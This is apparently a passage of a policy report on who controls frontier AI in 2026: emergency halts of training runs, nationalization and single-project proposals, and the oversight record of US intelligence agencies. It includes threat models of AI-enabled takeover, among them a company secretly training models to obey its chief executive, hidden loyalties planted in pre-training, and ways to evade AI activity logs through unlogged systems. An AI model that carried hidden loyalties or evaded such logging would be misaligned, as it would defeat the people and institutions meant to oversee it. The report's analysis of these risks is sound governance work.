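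No federal law clearly lets the president halt a dangerous training run. The Defense Production Act mostly covers making companies produce things. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only when there is a foreign interest, and export law only when there is a foreign recipient. An is-informed letter could slow a run by barring foreign staff from working on it, but the remaining employees could continue. The America First Policy Institute estimates that foreign staff make up over half of the researchers at top AI companies.

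Most proposals from around the time of the June order, including Amodei's, concern the release of finished models. On June 30 Anthropic added that any rules should apply equally to all frontier developers, and proposed scoring jailbreaks by four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, wants Congress to pass a law that restrains the government as well as the companies. He notes that the Food and Drug Administration can reject a drug only for reasons listed in statute, must explain its decisions in writing, and faces appeals inside the agency and then in court, though he doesn't want an exact copy of it.

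One option from the America First Policy Institute would extend the government's reach by having the president require leading companies to hand over a new model as soon as it beats their previous best on classified tests, even if they have no plans to release it. This would help officials spot a dangerous model before release. It would also give agencies the most capable AI in existence before the public knew about it, and the institute doesn't propose limits on what they could do with it.

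| Design | Trigger | Time limit | Role of the legislature | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The June 2026 order | Commerce sees an unacceptable risk of diversion | None | None beyond the 2018 statute | To Commerce, or to a court on narrow grounds |
| SB 1047 | A violation that poses an imminent threat to public safety | Set by the court | Passes the law | A judge decides first, and the developer can appeal |
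| Amodei's proposal | An outside assessment finds an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | None stated | Passes the law | Unspecified protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions |
| Ball's proposal | Reasons listed in a statute | None stated | Passes the law | Within the agency, then in court |
| America First Policy Institute's access option | A model beats its developer's previous best on secret tests | None | None; the president imposes it | None stated |

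The proposals cover the trigger in more detail than the time limit, although a time limit would have made the biggest difference in June. Federal courts already have a suitable rule for urgent cases. When a judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it can normally last no more than 14 days, with one extension for good cause. Under the same limit, Lutnick's order would have expired on June 26. Commerce would then have had to show a judge its evidence, and Anthropic could have presented its own tests. Judges can examine classified evidence privately, so secrecy need not prevent this review.

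The law could also require Congress to approve any long extension. The history of declared emergencies suggests that an order should lapse unless Congress votes to continue it, because the president can veto a vote to end it. But Congress often takes months to vote, and some models would do harm if an order lapsed in the meantime. A judge seems better suited to reviewing an order in the first few weeks, with Congress deciding whether a restriction should last longer than, say, three months.

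A power to halt training needs somewhat different rules. The evidence would be thinner, because outsiders would have no finished model to test. But developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the latest one, so a two-week pause mainly leaves them with idle chips and lost time. Lost time matters a great deal in a race, though, and a president could use a halt to let a favored competitor catch up. Officials should therefore have to disclose which company's training run they have halted, even when the reasons are secret.

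## Would nationalization concentrate power or check it?

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but it couldn't tell Anthropic what to build next, which a government that owned the company could do. Nationalization means the state taking ownership or full control of AI companies or their development work. Several politicians and writers proposed some version of it in 2026.

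Most advocates of nationalization wanted to take power away from a handful of rich executives, while their opponents feared that a president would end up with it instead. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on the arrangement, because people use "nationalization" to mean at least four different ones.

### Four arrangements under one name

Under full nationalization, the government owns the company and appoints its managers. If the company became part of an ordinary department, the president would control its models through a secretary whom the president can fire. Congress could instead set up a more independent public corporation. Either way, engineers could still refuse an order or quit, and Congress could cut off funding. But there would no longer be a private owner with a reason to refuse the government and the means to sue it. Anthropic sued the Pentagon for designating it a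 supply-chain risk, which a government laboratory could hardly have done.

A single government-led project puts all the most advanced development under one program. State ownership doesn't require this. The US government has owned two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952, and it founded Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos. A government could also run a single project without owning any company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it is doubtful that the act allows this. The project's director would control the models and answer to the president. Staff and contractors could refuse an order, but no outside developer would have a comparable model.

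When the government owns a minority stake in a company, the managers stay in control and can usually refuse its requests as they would any other small shareholder's. But the terms of the stake matter more than its size. A "golden share" lets its holder veto certain decisions, and the government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, some of them through golden shares.

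In soft nationalization, the state gains control through contracts, access rules, vetting and pressure, without taking ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how this control escalates. Officials first demand to see what companies are building, then require permission for some releases, and later draw the companies into classified work and decide who gets priority for chips and electricity. They seize companies outright only if these measures fail or a crisis hits. The article concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States, and the events of 2026 bear this out.

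A state can have a lot of control over AI companies without owning them. The Chinese government, for example, can steer them through data rules, model registration, state contracts and the allocation of computing power, so it has little need to seize them. The Cairo Review adds that a seizure could drive away the engineers who make the companies worth controlling.

| Arrangement | Who commands the models | Who could refuse an order |
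|---|---|---|
| Full state ownership | Government managers, usually under the president | Staff, by disobeying or quitting; Congress, by withholding money |
| Single government-led project | The project's director, usually under the president | Staff and contractors, with no comparable developer outside |
| Minority public stake | The company's managers | The company, unless the stake comes with a veto |
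| Soft nationalization | The company's managers, though officials control some releases and uses | The company, at the risk of losing contracts or access to markets |

The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington toward harder forms of nationalization: a model with alarming new abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. Two of these have partly happened, since models have found previously unknown software flaws and the military already uses AI models. The article still predicts that the companies will stay in private hands and come to resemble defense contractors. A takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, patents and the Constitution, and officials can get most of what they want without one.

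### The Senate's nationalization clause

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Congress would still have to act on any of these options, and it has not passed the bill.

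The clause got attention for the word "nationalization", but other parts of the bill would shift more power sooner. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the program and, on request, hand over whatever it needed, which could include code, training data and the model's weights. A company that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day. An executive department could therefore hold a working copy of every leading American model. The bill allows such requests only for the program's purposes, but it doesn't specify who may run the copies or when the department must delete them.

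The bill also gives Congress some control. The department would need Congress's approval to change the definition of a covered system, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's rationale is mainly security. Its list of incidents to test for includes loss of human control, deception by AI systems, use by foreign adversaries and threats to infrastructure, though it also mentions civil liberties and the labor market. Some people worried about AI catastrophe welcomed the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, and *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a MIRI researcher, called the bill "an exciting step". Most of the bill concerns testing, so supporting it doesn't necessarily mean supporting nationalization. But anyone who also fears a powerful executive has reason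 to ask what happens to the model weights.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included a similar clause in a draft AI bill in March 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) counts the bill's instruction to study nationalization among the parts that would damage American technological leadership.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own the companies for different reasons. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the June 18, 2026, announcement of his bill, says that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide its future. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans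 control Congress.

The bill would impose a one-time tax on every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, equal to 50% of its equity and payable in stock. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. The stock would go into a public fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations and promised everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

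The arithmetic barely works. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Paying out that much would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill is also meant to support.

According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have seats for people representing labor, privacy, public safety, AI safety and the management of large funds, but none for defense or intelligence. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

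With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, and it would need hardly any allies to pass its own proposals. Managers would still run the models from day to day. If the commissioners were independent, they could tell a company to resist a president who wanted help with domestic surveillance. But a president who controlled four of the seven commissioners would control half the votes at every large AI company. The summary does not specify the grounds for removing a commissioner, and President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies in 2025 before their terms had ended.

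The fund would also give the government a financial interest in the growth of AI. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a commission that did so might reduce everyone's yearly payment, which voters would notice.

### Trump's partnership

OpenAI's Sam Altman first pitched a smaller public stake to Trump in early 2025, and the talks centered on companies giving up shares voluntarily, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Altman proposed a stake of 5% in each leading company.

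A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion. At Sanders's payout rate, the stake would pay each American about $7 a year, so even stakes in several such companies would hardly make up for a lost job.

Trump took up the idea on June 5, hours after David Sacks attacked Sanders's version. He told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in a September 28 interview he ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies. But when asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he said, "I might." He also boasted that the government had made about $60 billion on its 10% of Intel. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in the company.

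These remarks don't cover who would control the models. Trump talks about a stake as an investment, and a small one without special rights would give him little formal say. But an administration that owned part of OpenAI and none of its competitors would have one more reason to favor OpenAI when it reviewed the companies' models.

### Public agencies or expropriation

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership of both companies if investors give up on them. They argue that the companies could fail financially even though people value their products, because training a frontier model is expensive, a newer one replaces it within months, and open models a few months behind are free to download.

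The plan would split each company in two. Research and product development would become public agencies like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the datacenters, much as they run water and electricity. Schneier and his co-author want models to be accountable to the public instead of shareholders, and they cite public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore.

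Splitting off the datacenters would help check power, because an agency that wanted to misuse a model would have to get computing power from someone else. It is less clear how the plan would check the president. Congress funds and oversees the existing national laboratories, but most of them belong to the Energy Department, whose secretary works for the president. "Democratic control" could therefore mean control by the same executive that some people fear will entrench itself.

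Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for them to fail. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers took the column as a call for a bailout, so he published a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, on November 2. In it he says that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, meaning whether the people or the oligarchs rule.

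Ackerman's confiscation plan would conflict with the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. He also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscation under a defense law would give their models to the president, who commands that state. He would need to explain how the people would keep the models away from the Pentagon afterward.

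| Proposal | What the public would own | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Nothing yet; officials would develop options | Security and loss of control |
| Bernie Sanders | Half of each large AI company | Wealth and democratic control |
| Altman | 5% of each leading company | Wealth |
| Trump | Perhaps some shares | Wealth, and making AI more popular |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic, if investors abandon them | Democratic control |
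| Ackerman | The AI companies, without compensation | Democratic control, in the language of weapons |

Of the 2026 ownership proposals, only the Senate bill rests mainly on security, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who made the fullest security case, rejected nationalization. It would therefore be unfair to blame the national security framing for most of these proposals. Still, a future president would inherit whatever institution Congress created and might not share its founders' aims.

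### What Sacks and Thierer fear

Sacks called Sanders's bill a "stupidity tax" that he could almost support, because he thinks AI executives brought it on themselves by predicting mass unemployment. But he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. Ma reports that Sacks told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency that they should fear a "central government AI" even more, since it could rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved behavior.

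This is a good objection to full ownership or a single project, where the same officials could set the model's politics and decide who gets benefits. It is weaker against a 5% stake without voting rights. The fusion Sacks describes also doesn't require the government to own shares. Officials gained their say over releases in 2026 through export controls and a voluntary framework, when the government owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic.

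Adam Thierer makes a broader case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes and profit sharing "soft" nationalization, which is not what "soft" means in this report. He rejects both because officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, whereas in a market these choices are settled by many companies trying and some failing. He would deal with the problems through broad taxes and general rules.

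Thierer's argument is mostly about innovation, but competition also limits power. A competitor has the skill to spot a rigged model and a reason to say so publicly. But his argument assumes that several companies will keep competing on roughly equal terms.

### When a company outgrows the state

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that they will. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the premise that people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and armies may need it to fight AI-run armies.

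Today this dependence is tolerable because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within a few months of each other. Cotra thinks that could change once AI greatly accelerates AI research, because a lead of the same few months might then mean a far larger gap in ability. If research sped up tenfold, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader's AI, Claude in Cotra's example, might then be so far ahead that neither competitors' systems nor ordinary institutions could defend against it, and people would have to rely on that same AI for protection.

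Private control of AI is not a safe default, even for someone whose main fear is the state. The leading company could sell the army and the police AI that it had secretly trained to obey its chief executive. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

How worrying this is depends on how fast AI research accelerates. In the conflicts of 2026, the government was clearly stronger than the company. Cotra's scenario begins later, when officials might need the company's AI to enforce an order like the one against Fable 5.

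She doesn't propose nationalization. Keeping several companies level would help, but it would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave them less time to make their models safe. She prefers two other rules:

- Companies would have to sell any model that they use internally to anyone who wanted to buy it.
- They would have to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this.

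A third party would check that companies complied with both rules. The sales rule would narrow the gap between a company and everyone else, but it conflicts with the security case for keeping the best hacking models away from criminals. If the NSA alone did the checking, the arrangement would protect the state from the company but give the public little protection against the state.

Nationalizing the leading AI company would transfer its lead to a president who already commands the army. The best argument for public control is that presidents face elections, courts and Congress in ways that company executives don't. But that argument is only as strong as those checks would be against a president with far better AI than anyone else.

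Forethought's *AGI and World Government* goes further toward public control, but only for one scenario. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. If the first project to build it might grow into a world government, the paper argues, the project should belong to a coalition of democratic governments under a temporary agreement. Partner governments could object to an order from Washington, which nobody in a purely American project would have the standing to do.

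### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how a single project and several projects would affect racing, security and power. It tentatively concludes that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is uncertain.

Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also end some useful rivalry, since competitors scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. The merger could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might centralize in response, and a project founded to beat China would be politically hard to pause.

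Whether nationalization would improve security is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on the government's best protection, but it is also a more tempting target, so foreign spies would probably attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves, or require them to.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would escape the scrutiny of competitors and have no commercial need to sell its best models to outsiders. It would also work more closely with the White House, because a president has limited time and can supervise one project more closely than five.

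Forethought says it could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could be secure enough, or Congress would never regulate a race between companies. The second possibility looks more likely after 2026, when the government relied on improvised orders and voluntary agreements. But how one weighs the risks matters most. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a lot of concentrated power to gain more time to prevent it.

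Others argue that rising training costs will lead to a single project anyway. Forethought replies that if revenue from AI is more than twice the cost of building it, the market has room for a second developer. It also suggests making the leader sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. This would cap the lead that worries Cotra, but would also give thieves more places to steal a nearly up-to-date model.

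### A toy example of capture

Several projects give a plotter more targets but also leave more people able to resist. To illustrate this tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose that each project has an independent 5% chance of capture, meaning that a leader or small group gains control of it and tries to use its AI to seize power.

With one project, the chance of capture is 5%. With three, the chance that at least one is captured is about 14.3% (1 − 0.95³), and the chance that all three are captured is 0.0125% (0.05³).

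With three projects, a plotter is therefore almost three times as likely to gain control of powerful AI, but it is 400 times less likely that nobody else will have comparable AI to resist with. Which number matters depends on whether the uncaptured projects can stop the captured ones. One assumption in the table is that a plotter who captures the only project always succeeds.

| Chance that uncaptured projects stop the plot | Chance of a takeover with three projects | Chance of a takeover with one project |
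|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 5% |
| 65% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 100% | 0.0125% | 5% |

On these numbers, three projects are safer if the uncaptured ones would win more than 65% of the time. Cotra's argument is a reason to doubt they would, because a captured project in the lead might be years ahead of them in ability. They would also struggle if the captured project's models already ran the army. A rule that kept all three projects close in ability would improve the uncaptured ones' chances, and so would spreading military contracts among the three.

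Independence is the weakest assumption. Suppose four of the five percentage points came from a single event that would capture all three projects, such as a president installing loyal managers in each. Even if uncaptured projects always won, the chance of a takeover would be at least 4%, so having three projects would help very little. Sanders's fund could link the projects this way by giving three competitors the same half-owner. Soft nationalization could too, if every company needed permission from the same few officials to release its models.

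A single project might also be easier or harder to capture than each of the three. If good guards and inspectors cut its risk of capture to 2%, the three would need to win about 86% of the time to be safer. If its greater power attracted more plotters and raised the risk to 10%, the three would need to win only 30% of the time.

### Could a single project resist misuse?

Some of the most detailed suggestions for such guards and inspectors come from Hastings-Woodhouse, who held semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Such interviews are a good way to collect ideas, but they can't show whether the ideas would work. The paper takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development, and it does not cover the risk of concentrated power. Its seven safety features mainly guard against accidents and loss of control, but several would also make misuse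 harder.

| Feature | How it could stop misuse | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian board with legal authority from Congress | It could block larger training runs and the use of new models inside the project | It would judge technical safety and have no say over strategic uses |
| A power for any staff member to pause training | One worried engineer could halt a suspicious run | Senior officials could soon restart it, and a finished model would keep working |
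| A dissent channel | A representative would argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous | Whether existing law protects people who use such channels is unsettled |
| A special inspector general | An auditor could demand records and hear from whistleblowers | Few people know both auditing and AI |
| A plan for an internal coup | Officials would know in advance how to shut the project down or call in the military | It would fail if the plotters commanded the military |

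The board is the most promising of these. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends filling it with technical experts, and suggests appointing them much like the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AI board would need a supermajority to let a model pass each major checkpoint, so the president's party could not approve a model alone.

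But a model can pass every safety test and still help a president spy on the opposition. Under this design, the board could stop a model that disobeyed its operators, but a perfectly obedient one would pass. The president could also halt any training run without anyone else's approval, which would be useful in a crisis but would also let a president stop work on a version trained to refuse illegal orders.

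Forethought instead proposes limiting the single project to safety testing and pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Private companies would get access to models close to the best, adapt them and compete to sell them. The public would have several suppliers, and no official could dictate how all of them trained their final products. However, a loyalty hidden in a model during pre-training might survive the companies' changes, so they would need enough access to look for one.

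Congress could also extend the board's authority to domestic uses of the models and forbid the president to dismiss its members without cause. These measures would work only if the project obeyed them, and Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it held enormous power. Competitors are harder to ignore because they can exist without the project's permission.

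## Can Congress, courts and watchdogs restrain security agencies?

People who want the NSA to handle AI risk can point out that democracies already live with powerful spy agencies. Congress can cut their funding, judges can rule their programs illegal, inspectors general can go through their files, and reporters sometimes find out what they are doing. In the 1970s these checks ended decades of illegal spying on Americans. The same checks might also restrain an agency that tests AI models.

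The argument has merit, but the same history shows that the checks usually worked late, and often only after someone had revealed what the agencies were keeping secret.

### What the Church Committee found

On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists inside the United States. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82-4 to investigate the intelligence agencies. Senator Frank Church of Idaho led the committee, which published its final reports in April 1976.

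The Church Committee found that three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945, without warrants. By the end of this program, called Shamrock, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 messages a month. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters and built an index of about 1.5 million names from them. The FBI had tried to break up political groups and destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation, and at one point it kept a list of at least 26,000 people to detain in a national emergency. When a senator asked the NSA's deputy director whether he had worried about the legality of the agency's spying, he replied that the subject hadn't come up.

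Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping suspected spies inside the country. The court meets in secret, and the chief justice picks its judges from the ordinary federal courts. Officials who wiretap outside the law can go to prison.

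President Ford's administration gave the Senate committee many documents but asked it not to reveal Shamrock. The committee voted to reveal it anyway. But in January 1976 the House deferred to the president, voting 246-124 to keep its own committee's report secret unless the White House cleared it. The public read the report only because someone leaked it.

### The court that said yes

The FISA court was supposed to prevent another Shamrock. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President Bush bypassed it by authorizing the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls without warrants and to collect phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials and the director of the FBI prepared to resign over part of the program, and Bush changed it. The public learned about the wiretapping in December 2005,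 when the *New York Times* published a story it had held for about a year.

In May 2006 the government asked the FISA court to approve the phone-records program under the PATRIOT Act, and the court agreed. More than a dozen of its judges renewed the program, usually every 90 days. The court's first opinion explaining why the law allowed the program came in August 2013, after the public had found out about it.

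The court caught some abuses. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking each day's records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the privacy rules had never worked properly. For several months the court made the NSA ask permission for almost every search, but it let the collection continue.

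Critics of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court often mention that it rejected only 11 of roughly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure understates the court's scrutiny a little, because judges often made the government change a request before approving it. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, reported changes to about a quarter of applications in one three-month period in 2013. The bigger problem was that the judges normally heard only from the government, so nobody argued against interpreting "relevant" records to mean everyone's records.

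Ordinary courts couldn't help, because a person has to show an injury to sue, and people don't know when an agency is secretly watching them. For this reason, the Supreme Court voted 5-4 in February 2013 to dismiss a challenge to a different surveillance law. Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the PATRIOT Act had never authorized the program.

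Congress banned bulk collection of phone records under the Patriot Act through the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, and the NSA stopped the practice that November. The new law also let the FISA court hear from outside lawyers and required the government to publish the court's important opinions, at least in summary. These reforms were useful, but they depended on Edward Snowden's leak, for which the government charged him with espionage.

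| Program | Began | What stopped it | Years it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamrock | 1945 | The defense secretary ended it during the Church Committee's investigation | 30 |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | The chief postal inspector refused to continue without approval from above | 20 |
| Wiretapping without warrants | 2001 | After the press exposed it, the government moved it under the FISA court | 5 |
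| Bulk collection of phone records | 2001 | A leak, a court ruling and a new law | 14 |

Once the public knew about the programs, correcting them took between a few months and two and a half years. Most of the delay came earlier, while the programs were secret. A 14-year lag like the one with phone records could do much more harm with AI, since Davidson expects the danger of a coup to appear and the outcome to be settled within one presidential term.

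The table also slightly supports the agencies' defenders, because officials sometimes stopped abuses themselves. The postal inspector ended the mail opening two years before the public heard about it, a check that would be lost if obedient AI ran the postal service.

### What happened to the watchdogs

An inspector general audits a federal agency from within and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled in *Storch v. Hegseth* that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

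Inspectors general had limited power over secret programs even before this. The law lets the defense secretary stop a Pentagon inspector's audit to protect national security, as long as the secretary tells Congress. An inspector examining how the NSA uses an unreleased model would need the Defense Department's cooperation.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, fared worse. In 2014 it studied the phone-records program and found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so the board had one member left, two short of the three it needed to take official action. Two of the removed members sued and won in May 2025 before Judge Walton, who had rebuked the NSA 16 years earlier. An appeals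 court put his order on hold that July, and the board still had one member at the end of the year.

So a president who doesn't want oversight can remove watchdogs and lose in court without having to reinstate them. Their replacements can still do honest work, but they know their predecessors were removed.

### A president who sent soldiers to parliament

These checks faced a harder test in South Korea. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

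Soldiers and security officials gave the lawmakers time to vote. The head of the army's special warfare command testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and that he hadn't carried out the order. A deputy director of the national intelligence service said he had refused to help arrest politicians. Yoon denied giving such orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

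The case is encouraging because a legislature and a court beat a president who was using force. But they won partly because people with guns declined to use them, and the vote might never have happened otherwise.

### Giving civilian agencies a share

Leicht's first remedy is to keep the intelligence agencies from taking over AI entirely. He argues that as long as civilian agencies take part, some political oversight survives and Congress can still change course. His example is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, which seemed close to being shut down before officials revived it because it did its job well.

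Congress set a precedent in 1946 when it gave control of nuclear energy to a civilian commission, after many scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb campaigned to keep it out of military hands. The same law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, so civilian control brought different people into the decisions but didn't make them public.

Civilian officials aren't necessarily gentler than security officials. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, took Fable 5 away from everyone with a letter containing almost no explanation. It also answers to the same president as the NSA, and a civilian agency can't force a president to cooperate. But its staff can delay, object and testify, and it answers to different congressional committees than the NSA does. This is a modest benefit, because a president would have to win over or replace more people.

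The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess frontier models, while the government still makes the final decision. The paper interprets Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The research centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and the AI companies don't pay them.

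This would be a good way to catch honest errors. But the Pentagon would choose the centers and pays for much of their work, so they would depend on the executive even though they were independent of the companies. An assessor who reported that the NSA was misusing models would be criticizing one of their center's important customers.

### Telling Congress

Several proposals would send Congress more information. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. She also wants to require reviewers who miss a reporting deadline to tell an inspector general or Congress, and to have any exceptions logged publicly. After 2025, Congress looks like the better recipient, because a president can dismiss inspectors general but can't remove members of Congress.

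The phone-records case shows that reporting to Congress in secret may achieve little. The intelligence committees knew about the program for years. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that the public would be angry to learn how the government had interpreted the PATRIOT Act, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining what he meant. In March 2013 he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so publicly.

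The Constitution protects what members say in Congress, so the executive can't prosecute a senator for reading a secret document aloud there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel put much of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the public record this way. Disclosure in Congress is one of the few checks that need no help from the executive, but the Senate can punish a member who does it, and most members would hesitate to risk exposing a real secret.

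If officials refuse to report, Congress can subpoena them, but the courts can be very slow to enforce a subpoena. The House demanded testimony from President Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019 and got it in June 2021, after Trump had left office. Officials can also send a report with no useful information, as Hegseth did with his six identical letters about Anthropic. Congress can act faster by withholding money. In 2003 it cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search enormous amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. But parts of the research moved to the NSA, with money from the secret budget.

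### Logs that report themselves

Forethought's more ambitious proposal would require agencies to log everything their AI systems do and preserve the logs as federal records. Other software would scan the logs and automatically send anything suspicious to an oversight body, such as the FISA court or a congressional committee. An AI system produces a written record as it works, so it is in principle much easier to audit than a clerk. In the 1960s, by contrast, the FBI kept its memos about illegal break-ins out of its ordinary files so that it could destroy them.

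A president could order the logging turned off, or an agency could run a second system that kept no logs. If the logs stayed inside the agency, nobody outside would notice that they had stopped, but if a court received them every day, judges would learn of a gap within hours instead of years. Somebody outside the agency would also have to compare the logs with its use of computing power to check for an unlogged system.

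Forethought also proposes giving Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), more capacity to examine AI in national security. The president can't fire the GAO's head, which is a big advantage over inspectors general. But under current law the GAO can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, so Congress would need to change that rule as well as add staff.

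Congress could add any of these safeguards to the defense and intelligence bills it passes every year. Forethought suggests this route because Congress has to pass those bills and accepts additions to them more readily than it passes separate bills. Forethought also concedes that some rules would slow the government's adoption of AI, and it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

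### Protecting people who talk

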